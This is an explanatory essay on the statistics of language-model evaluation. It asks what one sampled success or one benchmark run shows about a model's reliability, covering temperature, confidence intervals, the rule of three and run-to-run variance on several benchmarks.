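# Whether a single sampled run shows that an AI model has a reliable capability

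## What is being measured when a language model is run once?

A language model continues a text one small piece at a time, and most models in use today pick each piece partly at random. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Evaluators still tend to ask each question once, and people often treat a single right answer as evidence that a model "can" do something. How far it supports that claim depends partly on statistics and partly on what it takes to have an ability, which philosophers have long debated.

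A good test case is a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of extremely hard mathematics that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was run ten extra times on Tier 4 and in one of those runs solved Naskręcki's problem, which no model had solved before. NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* used the word "cracks" in its headline and reported in its summary that the model had produced one correct solution in 11 attempts.

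Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes 11 independent runs under identical conditions, each with more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning and no memory of the others. Only one run gave the right answer. Of the other ten, two submitted zero, three submitted estimates that were 6.4 to 6.8% too high, and five wrote programs that did not give the right answer. On a seven-point scale of progress through the official solution, the ten failures averaged 2.2 and the success scored 7. Naskręcki did the analysis with an AI tool, Claude Code, so the progress scores deserve less trust than the count of right answers. Someone who saw only the successful transcript would have a complete, correct solution and no sign that the other ten runs existed.

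### From scores to a sampled answer

The randomness enters at a specific place. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it in this form:

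$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A temperature below 1 increases those differences and concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits, while a temperature above 1 does the opposite.

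Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. A random-number generator makes the draws, and the number that starts it is called the sampling seed. The same seed and the same probabilities produce the same tokens. (A training seed affects training instead, so changing it produces a different model.) *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark with the same prompts, settings and judges, changing only the sampling seed.

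Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so software treats it as an instruction to decode greedily. Atil and colleagues found that even this setting does not guarantee identical outputs in practice. Many evaluators also no longer have the choice, because some models can only be sampled. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set a non-default temperature, or a non-default value of two related settings that cut off improbable tokens. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only a temperature of 1.

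Temperature affects how often a model succeeds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token, and their logits differ by 1. The formula then gives the higher-scored answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$, where $T$ is the temperature.

| Temperature | Higher-scored answer | Lower-scored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0 |

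If the higher-scored answer is correct, lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0 raises the success rate from 73% to 100%. If the lower-scored answer is correct, the same change reduces the success rate from 27% to zero, so an evaluator who decodes greedily gets a wrong answer every time. In both cases, the model and its scores for the two answers stay the same.

So a result can be stable and still be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) makes the same point about real models. Scores barely changed over five passes through the question set, but a model can give the same plausible wrong answer each time.

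Real answers run to thousands of tokens, and many different texts can end in the same final answer. The probability of a final answer is the total probability of all the texts that end in it, and greedy decoding may not find the most probable one. Suppose a model starts its solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method B always works, while method A works 45% of the time, depending on the next token. Sampling at these probabilities succeeds in 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 = 67% of attempts. Greedy decoding always fails, because it chooses A and then the more likely next token, which leads to a wrong answer.

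### The success rate belongs to a whole set-up

Behind each outcome, then, lies a probability. The success rate $p$ of an item (one question or task) is the probability that a fixed model, with fixed settings and a fixed grader, succeeds at that item on one attempt. The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define this quantity as an expected value, which in slightly simplified notation is

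$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is everything the system does in response, $\pi$ gives the probability of each response, and $r$ is 1 if the grader accepts the response and 0 if it does not. In words: take every response the system might produce, keep those that the grader would accept, and add up their probabilities. With two possible answers this is trivial. For Naskręcki's problem nobody can list the responses, so evaluators estimate $p$ by repeating the attempt, and one success in 11 suggests a value somewhere around 9%, very loosely. Repeating an attempt changes the outcome and leaves $p$ where it was. A success rate of 9% is as definite a fact about a system as a success rate of 100%.

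A success rate describes the whole system, and the model is only one part of that system. The scaffold, which is the program that gives the model its task and carries out its tool calls, can greatly affect the rate. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues graded by automated tests. Devstral-2, an open-weights coding model, solved 63.5% of the issues in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, averaged over ten passes in each at the same temperature.

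Prompt wording can similarly change a model's success rate on a single question without changing its average. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times per prompt. On one question, the model succeeded 61 percentage points more often when the prompt said "Please answer" than when it said "I order you to answer". On another, it succeeded 63 points less often with "Please answer". The differences canceled out over the whole set.

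The result of a run can also depend on the model's tools and computing budget. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another previously unsolved Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, according to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis. Without a way to look up papers, its success rate on that problem would presumably have been much lower. The effect of budget is less clear. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% on the easier tiers with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with a limit ten times as high. But GPT-5 had hit the lower limit on only 3% of problems, so the larger budget probably does not explain the whole gain, and some of it may be chance variation between the two runs.

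A grader can mark a successful response as a failure. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a scoring program that read only the first character of each response. When a model reasoned before answering, its response began with a word like "The" or "Let", and the program marked it wrong regardless of its final answer. Searching the same responses for phrases that announce a final answer recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average. The changelog of Epoch AI's expert benchmark *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a faulty grader for one problem. Epoch AI regraded the existing solutions in January 2026 and found that five model configurations had solved it.

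### One attempt per item

In this field, "run" can mean either one complete attempt by a model at one item or one pass through a whole benchmark with one attempt per item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a pass over hundreds of tasks is still a single run if each task got one attempt under one set of surrounding conditions. The single-run score is the share of items the model passes in one run through the benchmark. It estimates pass@1, the average of $p$ over the items.

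Bjarnason and colleagues trace the habit of running a model once to the evaluation of code generation. Tests of agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) adopted their methods from there. Bjarnason and colleagues describe single runs as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, and complain that reports seldom give the number of runs behind a pass@1 figure. Atil and colleagues suggest cost and computing time as the reason, which is plausible, since few teams will pay for ten passes through a benchmark when one already gives them a score. The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens over 120 passes, or about 213 million tokens for each pass through 500 tasks.

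There is a respectable argument for the habit as well. Luck on individual items partly cancels out over a few hundred of them, so one pass can give a usable estimate of the average. It says much less about any particular item. GPT-5 Pro illustrates this in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*: it solved six problems in a web-app run and six in a run on Epoch AI's own scaffold. The scores are identical, but the two runs together solved eight problems, so they had only four in common. (Since the scaffolds differed, chance may not account for all of the mismatch.)

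### Three claims that a success may support

Someone who reports that a model solved a problem may be making any of three claims. A claim of possibility is that the model can solve the problem at all, so $p$, its probability of success on that problem, is above zero. A claim of average performance is that the model succeeds at some rate over a set of problems. A claim of dependable success is that $p$ is high enough for a user who asks once to count on the answer.

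According to Epoch AI's figures for October 2025, the best score from one pass through FrontierMath's easier tiers was 29%, but across all runs of all models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI recommends the first figure to anyone who wants to use a model on such problems and reads the second as a sign of what is "within reach". It treats solving those problems reliably as a further step that later models might take. On FrontierMath, a single correct answer is meaningful evidence of ability because the answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions that are impractical to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing alone gives a $p$ of 25%.

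An average score can also hide whether a model is dependable. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of a system that succeeds at one task 20% of the time and at another 80% of the time, where the harder task comes up three times as often. Its average is 35%, which matches neither task. Likewise, a score of 50% could come from a model that always solves half the items and never the rest, or from one that has an even chance on every item, and distinguishing the two takes more than a single pass. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose the root causes of failures, ran every case three times and separated the cases solved in all three passes from those solved in only some. For the weaker of its two models, about a third of the cases were solved in only some passes. Two common measures capture this difference. Pass@k measures whether at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds,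 and pass^k measures whether all of them do.

The mathematics does not determine how high $p$ must be before success counts as dependable. Meincke and colleagues tried three thresholds on their 100 attempts per question: all correct, at least 90 correct, and at least 51 correct. The share of questions on which GPT-4o passed exceeded 25%, the score expected from guessing, by 5 percentage points at the strictest threshold, 11 at the middle one and 22 at the loosest. They conclude that the model did not significantly beat random guessing at the strictest threshold. That conclusion is too harsh, because the 25% baseline fits only a guesser who picks one option and repeats it on every attempt, and a guesser who picked afresh each time would almost never get 100 out of 100 on any question. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the results show that the pass rate depends on the threshold, since all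 three figures come from one set of answers by one model.

A reliable capability is therefore a success rate above a stated threshold, on a stated range of items and under stated settings. "GPT-5.4 can solve Naskręcki's problem" is true as a claim of possibility, but it includes none of these details. A claim of reliable capability would need them, for example that at least 90% of attempts succeed on problems of this kind, with code execution and this token budget. One success in 11 runs does not support such a claim. All 11 runs went through the same three opening sub-steps, and Naskręcki judges that the model can reliably do only those.

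## What can be inferred from one correct answer or one benchmark run?

To a first approximation, repeated attempts at one item are tosses of a biased coin. Each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability $p$, and no attempt affects the next. The probability of exactly $s$ successes in $n$ attempts is then

$$P(s \mid p) = \binom{n}{s}\, p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}$$

where $\binom{n}{s}$ counts the orders in which the successes can fall. For one success in one attempt, the formula reduces to $p$.

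Statisticians turn one correct answer into an interval by excluding every value of the success probability $p$ that makes the result too improbable. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. It excludes values of $p$ below 0.025, because a model with such a value would succeed less than 2.5% of the time. It excludes no high values, because a model with $p = 1$ would certainly succeed. The exact interval therefore runs from 0.025 to 1. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) uses it to bound how often a model fails every attempt at a task.

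The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, which is a distribution of belief over $p$ before the attempt, and multiplies it by the probability of the result. A uniform prior treats all values of $p$ as equally likely. One success then gives a distribution with density $2p$, whose mean is 2/3. Under that distribution, there is a 25% chance that $p$ is below one half and a less than 10% chance that it is above 0.95. The mean also depends heavily on the prior. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the uniform prior gives a mean of $(s+1)/(n+2)$, as if the evaluator had already seen one success and one failure. This prior is much too generous for a problem that no model has ever solved.

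Additional attempts quickly reduce the uncertainty about a model's success rate. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem once in 11 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 41% for its success rate. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the ten failures.

### Successes without a failure

Suppose instead that every attempt succeeds. Someone who wants to rely on the model only worries that $p$ is too low, so a one-sided bound is enough. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$, and the evaluator rejects any $p$ for which this falls below 5%. A model with $p = 0.95$ succeeds on 58 attempts in a row 5.1% of the time and on 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. It therefore takes 59 straight successes to support a claim that $p$ is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, and 299 to support a claim of at least 0.99. If exactly one attempt fails, the 0.95 claim requires 93 attempts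 instead of 59.

There is a shortcut for runs of this kind. Write $f = 1 - p$ for the failure rate and look for the largest $f$ that the data still allow:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$, so $f \approx 3/n$. After $n$ successes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$.

| Attempts, all successful | Exact lower bound on $p$ | Approximation, $1 - 3/n$ |
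|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | below zero |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.700 |
| 30 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 59 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| 299 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, says its origin is unknown and that the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. In drug trials, the rule gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient has shown. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, since $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$.

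The rule also applies to failures. If a model fails $n$ times without a success, $p$ could still be about $3/n$. The rule also guards against misreading a standard error of zero. The usual formula for a standard error multiplies the observed success rate by the observed failure rate, so it gives zero after any unbroken run of successes, however short. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this zero does not establish that $p$ is 1.

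### Ruling out a guess is easier than ruling out unreliability

A correct answer can come from a dependable model, from a model that usually fails, or from a blind guess. The likelihood ratio compares two such explanations by dividing the probability of the result under the first by its probability under the second. The odds of the first explanation against the second after seeing the result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

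A correct answer to a multiple-choice item with four options is 3.8 times as likely from a solver with $p = 0.95$ as from blind guessing (0.95/0.25). If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the ratio rises to 950. On both items, however, a correct answer is about 3.2 times as likely from the solver with $p = 0.95$ as from one with $p = 0.3$ (0.95/0.3). Making the answer harder to guess does not change this ratio, because the unreliable solver is not guessing.

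| Rival to $p = 0.95$ | One correct answer | Five correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among 4 options | 3.8 to 1 | 790 to 1 |
| Blind guess among 1,000 answers | 950 to 1 | over 700 trillion to 1 |
| Solver with $p = 0.3$ | 3.2 to 1 | 320 to 1 |
| Solver with $p = 0.8$ | 1.2 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

(The figures for five guesses assume a fresh guess each time. Only different items can expose a model that always picks the same letter.)

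Whether 3.2 to 1 is enough depends on the starting odds. For a problem at the edge of what models can do, someone might reasonably start out thinking that $p = 0.3$ is nine times as likely as $p = 0.95$. After one correct answer, they should still think it almost three times as likely. A correct answer that nobody could have guessed is therefore strong evidence that the model can solve the problem, but weak evidence that it can do so reliably.

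Failures are more informative than successes here. One wrong answer favours $p = 0.3$ over $p = 0.95$ by 0.7/0.05, or 14 to 1, which more than cancels two correct answers. The last row of the table shows that five straight successes barely separate a model that fails one time in 20 from one that fails one time in five.

### Two models that score 60%

The score from one benchmark run doesn't show how reliably a model answers each item, even though the run includes hundreds of attempts. Suppose model A has a probability of $p = 0.6$ of answering any item correctly, while model B has $p = 1$ on 60% of the items and $p = 0$ on the rest. Both have an expected single-run score of 60%. But if a user picks an item at random and asks it five times, the chance of getting five correct answers is 7.8% ($0.6^5$) for A and 60% for B.

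Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, draws the same contrast for an arbitrary average. Liu considers yes-or-no questions where a user takes the majority answer of several attempts. With three votes, A's accuracy would rise from 60% to 64.8%, while B's would stay at 60% however many votes the user collected. The difference between A and B therefore matters in practice even to someone who only cares about averages.

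An evaluator cannot tell A from B with one attempt per item. On a randomly drawn item, either model passes with probability 0.6. The uncertainty comes from how the answer is sampled for A and from which item is drawn for B, but the evaluator sees only a pass or a fail, and any given sequence of passes and fails is equally likely from either model. Testing ten thousand more items this way would not help, because the results would still follow the same distribution for both models.

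On a fixed list of items, any pattern of passes and fails from a single run could have come from a model that always passes the items it passed and always fails the others.

Liu gives a formula for what goes missing. If $\mu$ is the average of $p$ over the items, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

$\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much items differ, and $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ measures how much attempts at the same item differ. The two terms add up to 0.24 for both models, but all of the variation is between attempts for A and between items for B. A single run gives the total but doesn't show how it divides between the two terms.

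A second attempt at each item reveals the split.

| Two attempts at a random item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 36% | 60% |
| One succeeds, one fails | 48% | 0% |
| Both fail | 16% | 40% |

The same reasoning answers a question that users care about: if the model got an item right, how likely is it to do so again? Both attempts succeed on a share $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ of items, and the first succeeds on a share $\mathbb{E}[p]$, so the chance of a repeat is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$. A single run estimates only the denominator. For a model that averages 60%, the repeat rate could be anything from 60%, as for A, to 100%, as for B. (How often real systems repeat their successes is an empirical matter.)

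How far to trust a model's result on one item depends as much on its results on other items as on the result itself. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give an example with a large set of coins, each tossed twice. Two heads, two tails, heads then tails, and tails then heads each turn up for about a quarter of the coins. Almost every coin must then be close to fair, since a mixture of biased coins with the same average would give more matching pairs. So even a coin that came up heads twice is probably fair. In the same way, two correct answers in two runs on one item deserve less trust if the model's results on the other items change from run to run.

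Two attempts per item still give only limited information about how $p$ varies across items. Tian and colleagues prove that $t$ tosses per coin carry no information beyond the first $t$ moments of the distribution of $p$, which are the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^t$. Singh and Singh apply this result to language models. Adding items makes the estimates of those averages more precise but provides no information about higher moments. A and B are easier to identify than most distributions, because two attempts on each of enough items determine them completely. For example, if the two attempts never disagree, every $p$ must be 0 or 1.

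An evaluation with 16 attempts per problem can leave much unknown about a model's reliability. Singh and Singh used published records of 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, at each of 128 mathematics problems to calculate what such an evaluation could establish. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, its results would be equally consistent with a model that fails all of 1,000 attempts on 7.6% of problems and one that does so on 0.003%. Based on the full records, the figure is about 3%.

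Their theorem covers items drawn at random from a pool and uses only the number of successes per item. On a fixed benchmark, enough attempts at each item can in principle determine each item's success probability $p$ separately. With only one attempt per item, though, the interval for each $p$ covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

The one exception is when a model answers a multiple-choice item with its first token, without reasoning beforehand. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can then read $p$ directly, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. One pass would show 0.6 on every item for A, and a mixture of ones and zeros for B. The method does not work when the model reasons first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on all the reasoning it might have produced.

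### When the coin-toss model fails

The calculations above assume independent attempts, a fixed model version and correct grading. They also assume that someone reports the attempts whatever their outcome.

Independence fails most obviously when every attempt uses the same sampling seed and the software reproduces the same tokens. Fifty-nine successes then provide no more evidence than one. Liu mentions less visible causes, such as serving software that reuses a hidden state from an earlier call, or feedback from one call to the next. When attempts tend to succeed or fail together for such reasons, assuming independence makes the lower bound on $p$ from a run of successes too high.

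A model's version can change without the evaluator noticing. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a set of 100 simple questions about compass directions, 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, although the documentation appeared to describe the same version. The gap is small, and the model is long out of date. But they also found that some interfaces can update the model automatically, so a string of successes could come from two models with different values of $p$ and not give an accurate estimate of either value.

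Grading errors do the most damage when success is rare. If a grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a model solves an item 1% of the time, the grader will pass about 6% of attempts, and only about one in six of those passes will be a correct answer. Grading errors also limit how much a hard-to-guess answer can prove. If the grader accepts just 1% of wrong answers, the ratio of 950 to 1 falls to about 86 to 1. Repeating the attempt does not help when the grader makes the same mistake every time.

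Selective reporting weakens the evidence from a success even if each attempt was independent and correctly graded. If someone tries up to ten times and announces only that the model succeeded, a model with $p = 0.3$ will lead to an announcement 97% of the time. The announcement is then only 1.03 times as likely for a model with $p = 0.95$ as for one with $p = 0.3$. Trying many items has a similar effect. A model with a 2% chance on each of 50 hard problems will solve at least one of them in 64% of runs. A headline about the problem it happened to solve is weak evidence of its success rate on that problem, and readers need to know the number of attempts and items before they can use any of the ratios above.

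### The case for running a benchmark once

None of this makes single runs a bad way to estimate an average. For that purpose the argument in their favour is strong, and Miller supplies most of it. Treat the items as random draws from a larger pool of possible questions. With $N$ items and an average of $\mu$, the standard error of a single-run score, which is the typical size of its error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}}$$

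For an average score of 60% on 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. The formula accounts for variation from both the choice of items and the randomness of each attempt, and an evaluator can apply it to data from one run. It gives the same result for models A and B, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which one produced the score.

When the benchmark questions are fixed, a model's score changes between runs only because its answers do. A's score varies at least as much as that of any other model with the same average, while B would score exactly 60% every time.

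Repeating the same items is also an inefficient way to make the average score more precise. In an example of Miller's, the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four attempts per item then halve the variance of the score, and even unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of it. Using the same total number of attempts on four times as many items, with one attempt each, would cut the variance to a quarter. New items also broaden the test. As Milletarì and Kundu note, extra attempts cannot correct for a set of tasks that represents real use poorly.

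Some evidence suggests that the reasoning works in practice. Blackwell and colleagues found steadier averages on a set of 5,760 questions than on their set of 100. At default settings, five of their six models needed at most four runs through the larger set before the 95% prediction interval for the average was narrower than one percentage point. Those were short answers from 2024 models, and long agentic tasks may well be noisier. Small benchmarks are a bigger problem for this reasoning, because with 50 items and an average of 60%, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points.

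The defence also works only if the evaluator wants just the average. Spending the whole budget on new items gives the most precise estimate of pass@1 that the budget allows, but no information about whether the model behaves like A or like B. Even a second attempt at a random sample of the items would provide some.

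## How much do results change between runs, seeds and temperatures?

Bjarnason and colleagues made ten attempts at each of 500 software issues in every setting they tested, enough to show how much a single-run score varies by chance. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Devstral-2, and DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding. Each model ran in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym and a minimal one they wrote called nano-agent. In each scaffold, it ran at two temperatures, zero and a value the model's developer uses or suggests. This gave 12 settings and 60,000 attempts in total.

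In each setting, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. For example, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1 averaged 31.4%, but its individual runs scored from 28.8% to 32.4%.

A range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation, the typical distance of one run's score from the average, is a better measure. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, two runs of the same system will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers claim improvements of about this size based on one run each.

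The scores could have varied more than they did. If every issue had the same success rate, as for model A above, a score near 34% would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points over 500 issues. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5. The square of that ratio is about one half, so very roughly half of the variance in its pass-or-fail results came from differences between attempts at the same issue. The other half came from differences in difficulty between issues. (Ten runs pin down a standard deviation only loosely, so the true share could easily be a third or two thirds.)

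### How two attempts part ways

Repeated attempts at the same issue diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1, the median position of the first differing token was 5. At temperature 0 it was 56, still very early in an attempt thousands of tokens long.

In one example, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero to fix an issue in the web framework Django were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first attempt searched a single file whose location the model had assumed. It found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, so it read more of the code, and it fixed the issue.

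Not every early difference matters this much, since nearly all pairs of attempts diverge early and many issues still have the same outcome in every run. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because small differences have more steps in which to grow. That is plausible, but their experiment did not compare tasks of different lengths.

The study has other limits. Its models have 32 and 123 billion parameters, and they are well behind the strongest current systems, which may be steadier on issues as easy as these. It covers only one kind of work, and neither scaffold shortened or summarised the conversation as it grew, though many commercial agents do. Epoch AI has also since rated SWE-Bench-Verified as flawed. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, an attempt can pass or fail on an arbitrary coding choice, and some of the measured variation then has little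 to do with ability. These limits don't cast doubt on the finding that scores move by a few points, but the exact figures shouldn't be applied to another model or benchmark.

### Thirty problems

The same kind of luck changes the score much more on a small benchmark. AIME 2024, a set of American mathematics competition problems that developers often use to test reasoning models, has only 30 items, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models on it with 20 sampling seeds each.

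They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points on their mathematics benchmarks. The 15-point figure can't be right for AIME, because independent attempts at 30 problems can produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points. It probably describes the gap between the best and worst runs. Their main results, which use ten seeds per model, are more believable. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model R1, scored 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Most of the other models had standard deviations between 3 and 8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, R1-Distill-1.5B had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although that estimate rests on only three seeds.

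Random variation this large can be mistaken for improvement. Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks for three models they made by further training R1-Distill-1.5B. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the AIME 2024 evaluation with ten seeds, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the original model. None of the differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, another model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 37.0%, and its improvement held across benchmarks, so the method can detect a real improvement.

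### Temperature moves the average as well as the spread

Changing the temperature can change an item's success rate $p$, unlike changing the sampling seed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature had a very large effect on one model and almost none on the other two. The table gives average percentage scores over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Model and scaffold | Developer's temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
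|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in one scaffold and 15 lower in the other with greedy decoding (temperature zero). These gaps are too large to be chance, since each score is an average of ten runs. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, by 10.5 points at the developers' temperatures but trails it by 3.1 at zero. An evaluator who tested both models only at zero would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse.

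Bjarnason and colleagues explain the loss by saying that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The earlier example of methods A and B shows how that can happen: greedy decoding commits to the likelier opening even when a less likely one works better. They did not test the explanation, though, and it does not account for why Devstral-2 was unaffected. (Its suggested temperature is already close to zero, which may be all there is to it.)

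The last column shows that the standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero in any of the six pairs. It was higher in four, but with ten runs each, those increases are too small to mean much.

On mathematics, Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points for some models, and higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy but more variation between seeds. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model rather than using one value for all. This compares models at their best more fairly, but a user who keeps the default settings may get lower accuracy.

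Developers of reasoning models mostly sample. DeepSeek evaluated its distilled R1 models at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged 64 attempts per problem, according to a list of settings that Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled. The same list shows that practice was far from uniform in early 2025. The results for two other groups of models, LIMO and Oat-Zero, came from temperature zero and a single attempt per problem. Given what greedy decoding did to DeepSWE-preview, it is hard to tell whether a gap between two papers with such different settings reflects the models or the temperature. (Whether a temperature is part of the model or a condition of its use is a question for theories of ability.)

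As described earlier, evaluators cannot set the temperature on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) reports that the setting had already been removed from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Everyone who tests such a model therefore tests it at the temperature its users get, which removes a source of confusion. But evaluators can no longer lower the temperature, the easiest way to reduce variation, so they have to run more attempts to get a steadier estimate.

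### One refusal out of five

Random sampling affects whether a model complies with a request as well as whether it answers correctly. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often a single run would match the most common label among the five seeds for each request. The rate was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.

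These percentages are somewhat too high, because the single run is one of the five used to determine the majority result. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time and otherwise answers in full, a run picked from a set of five agrees with the majority of that set 69% of the time on average, whereas a new run would agree only half the time. The real agreement at a temperature of 1 is therefore probably below 90%.

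Most requests got fairly consistent responses, however. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses, pooled over seeds and temperatures, had the same label. Of the 112 requests that involved copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the difference is large. A single run is fairly reliable for requests that a model nearly always refuses, but not for those near the boundary between refusal and compliance, so the overall agreement rate depends on how many of each kind the test includes. It is unknown whether larger models' responses vary as much.

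### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

As Atil and colleagues found, even greedy decoding can give different texts for the same prompt. The cause lies in how computers add.

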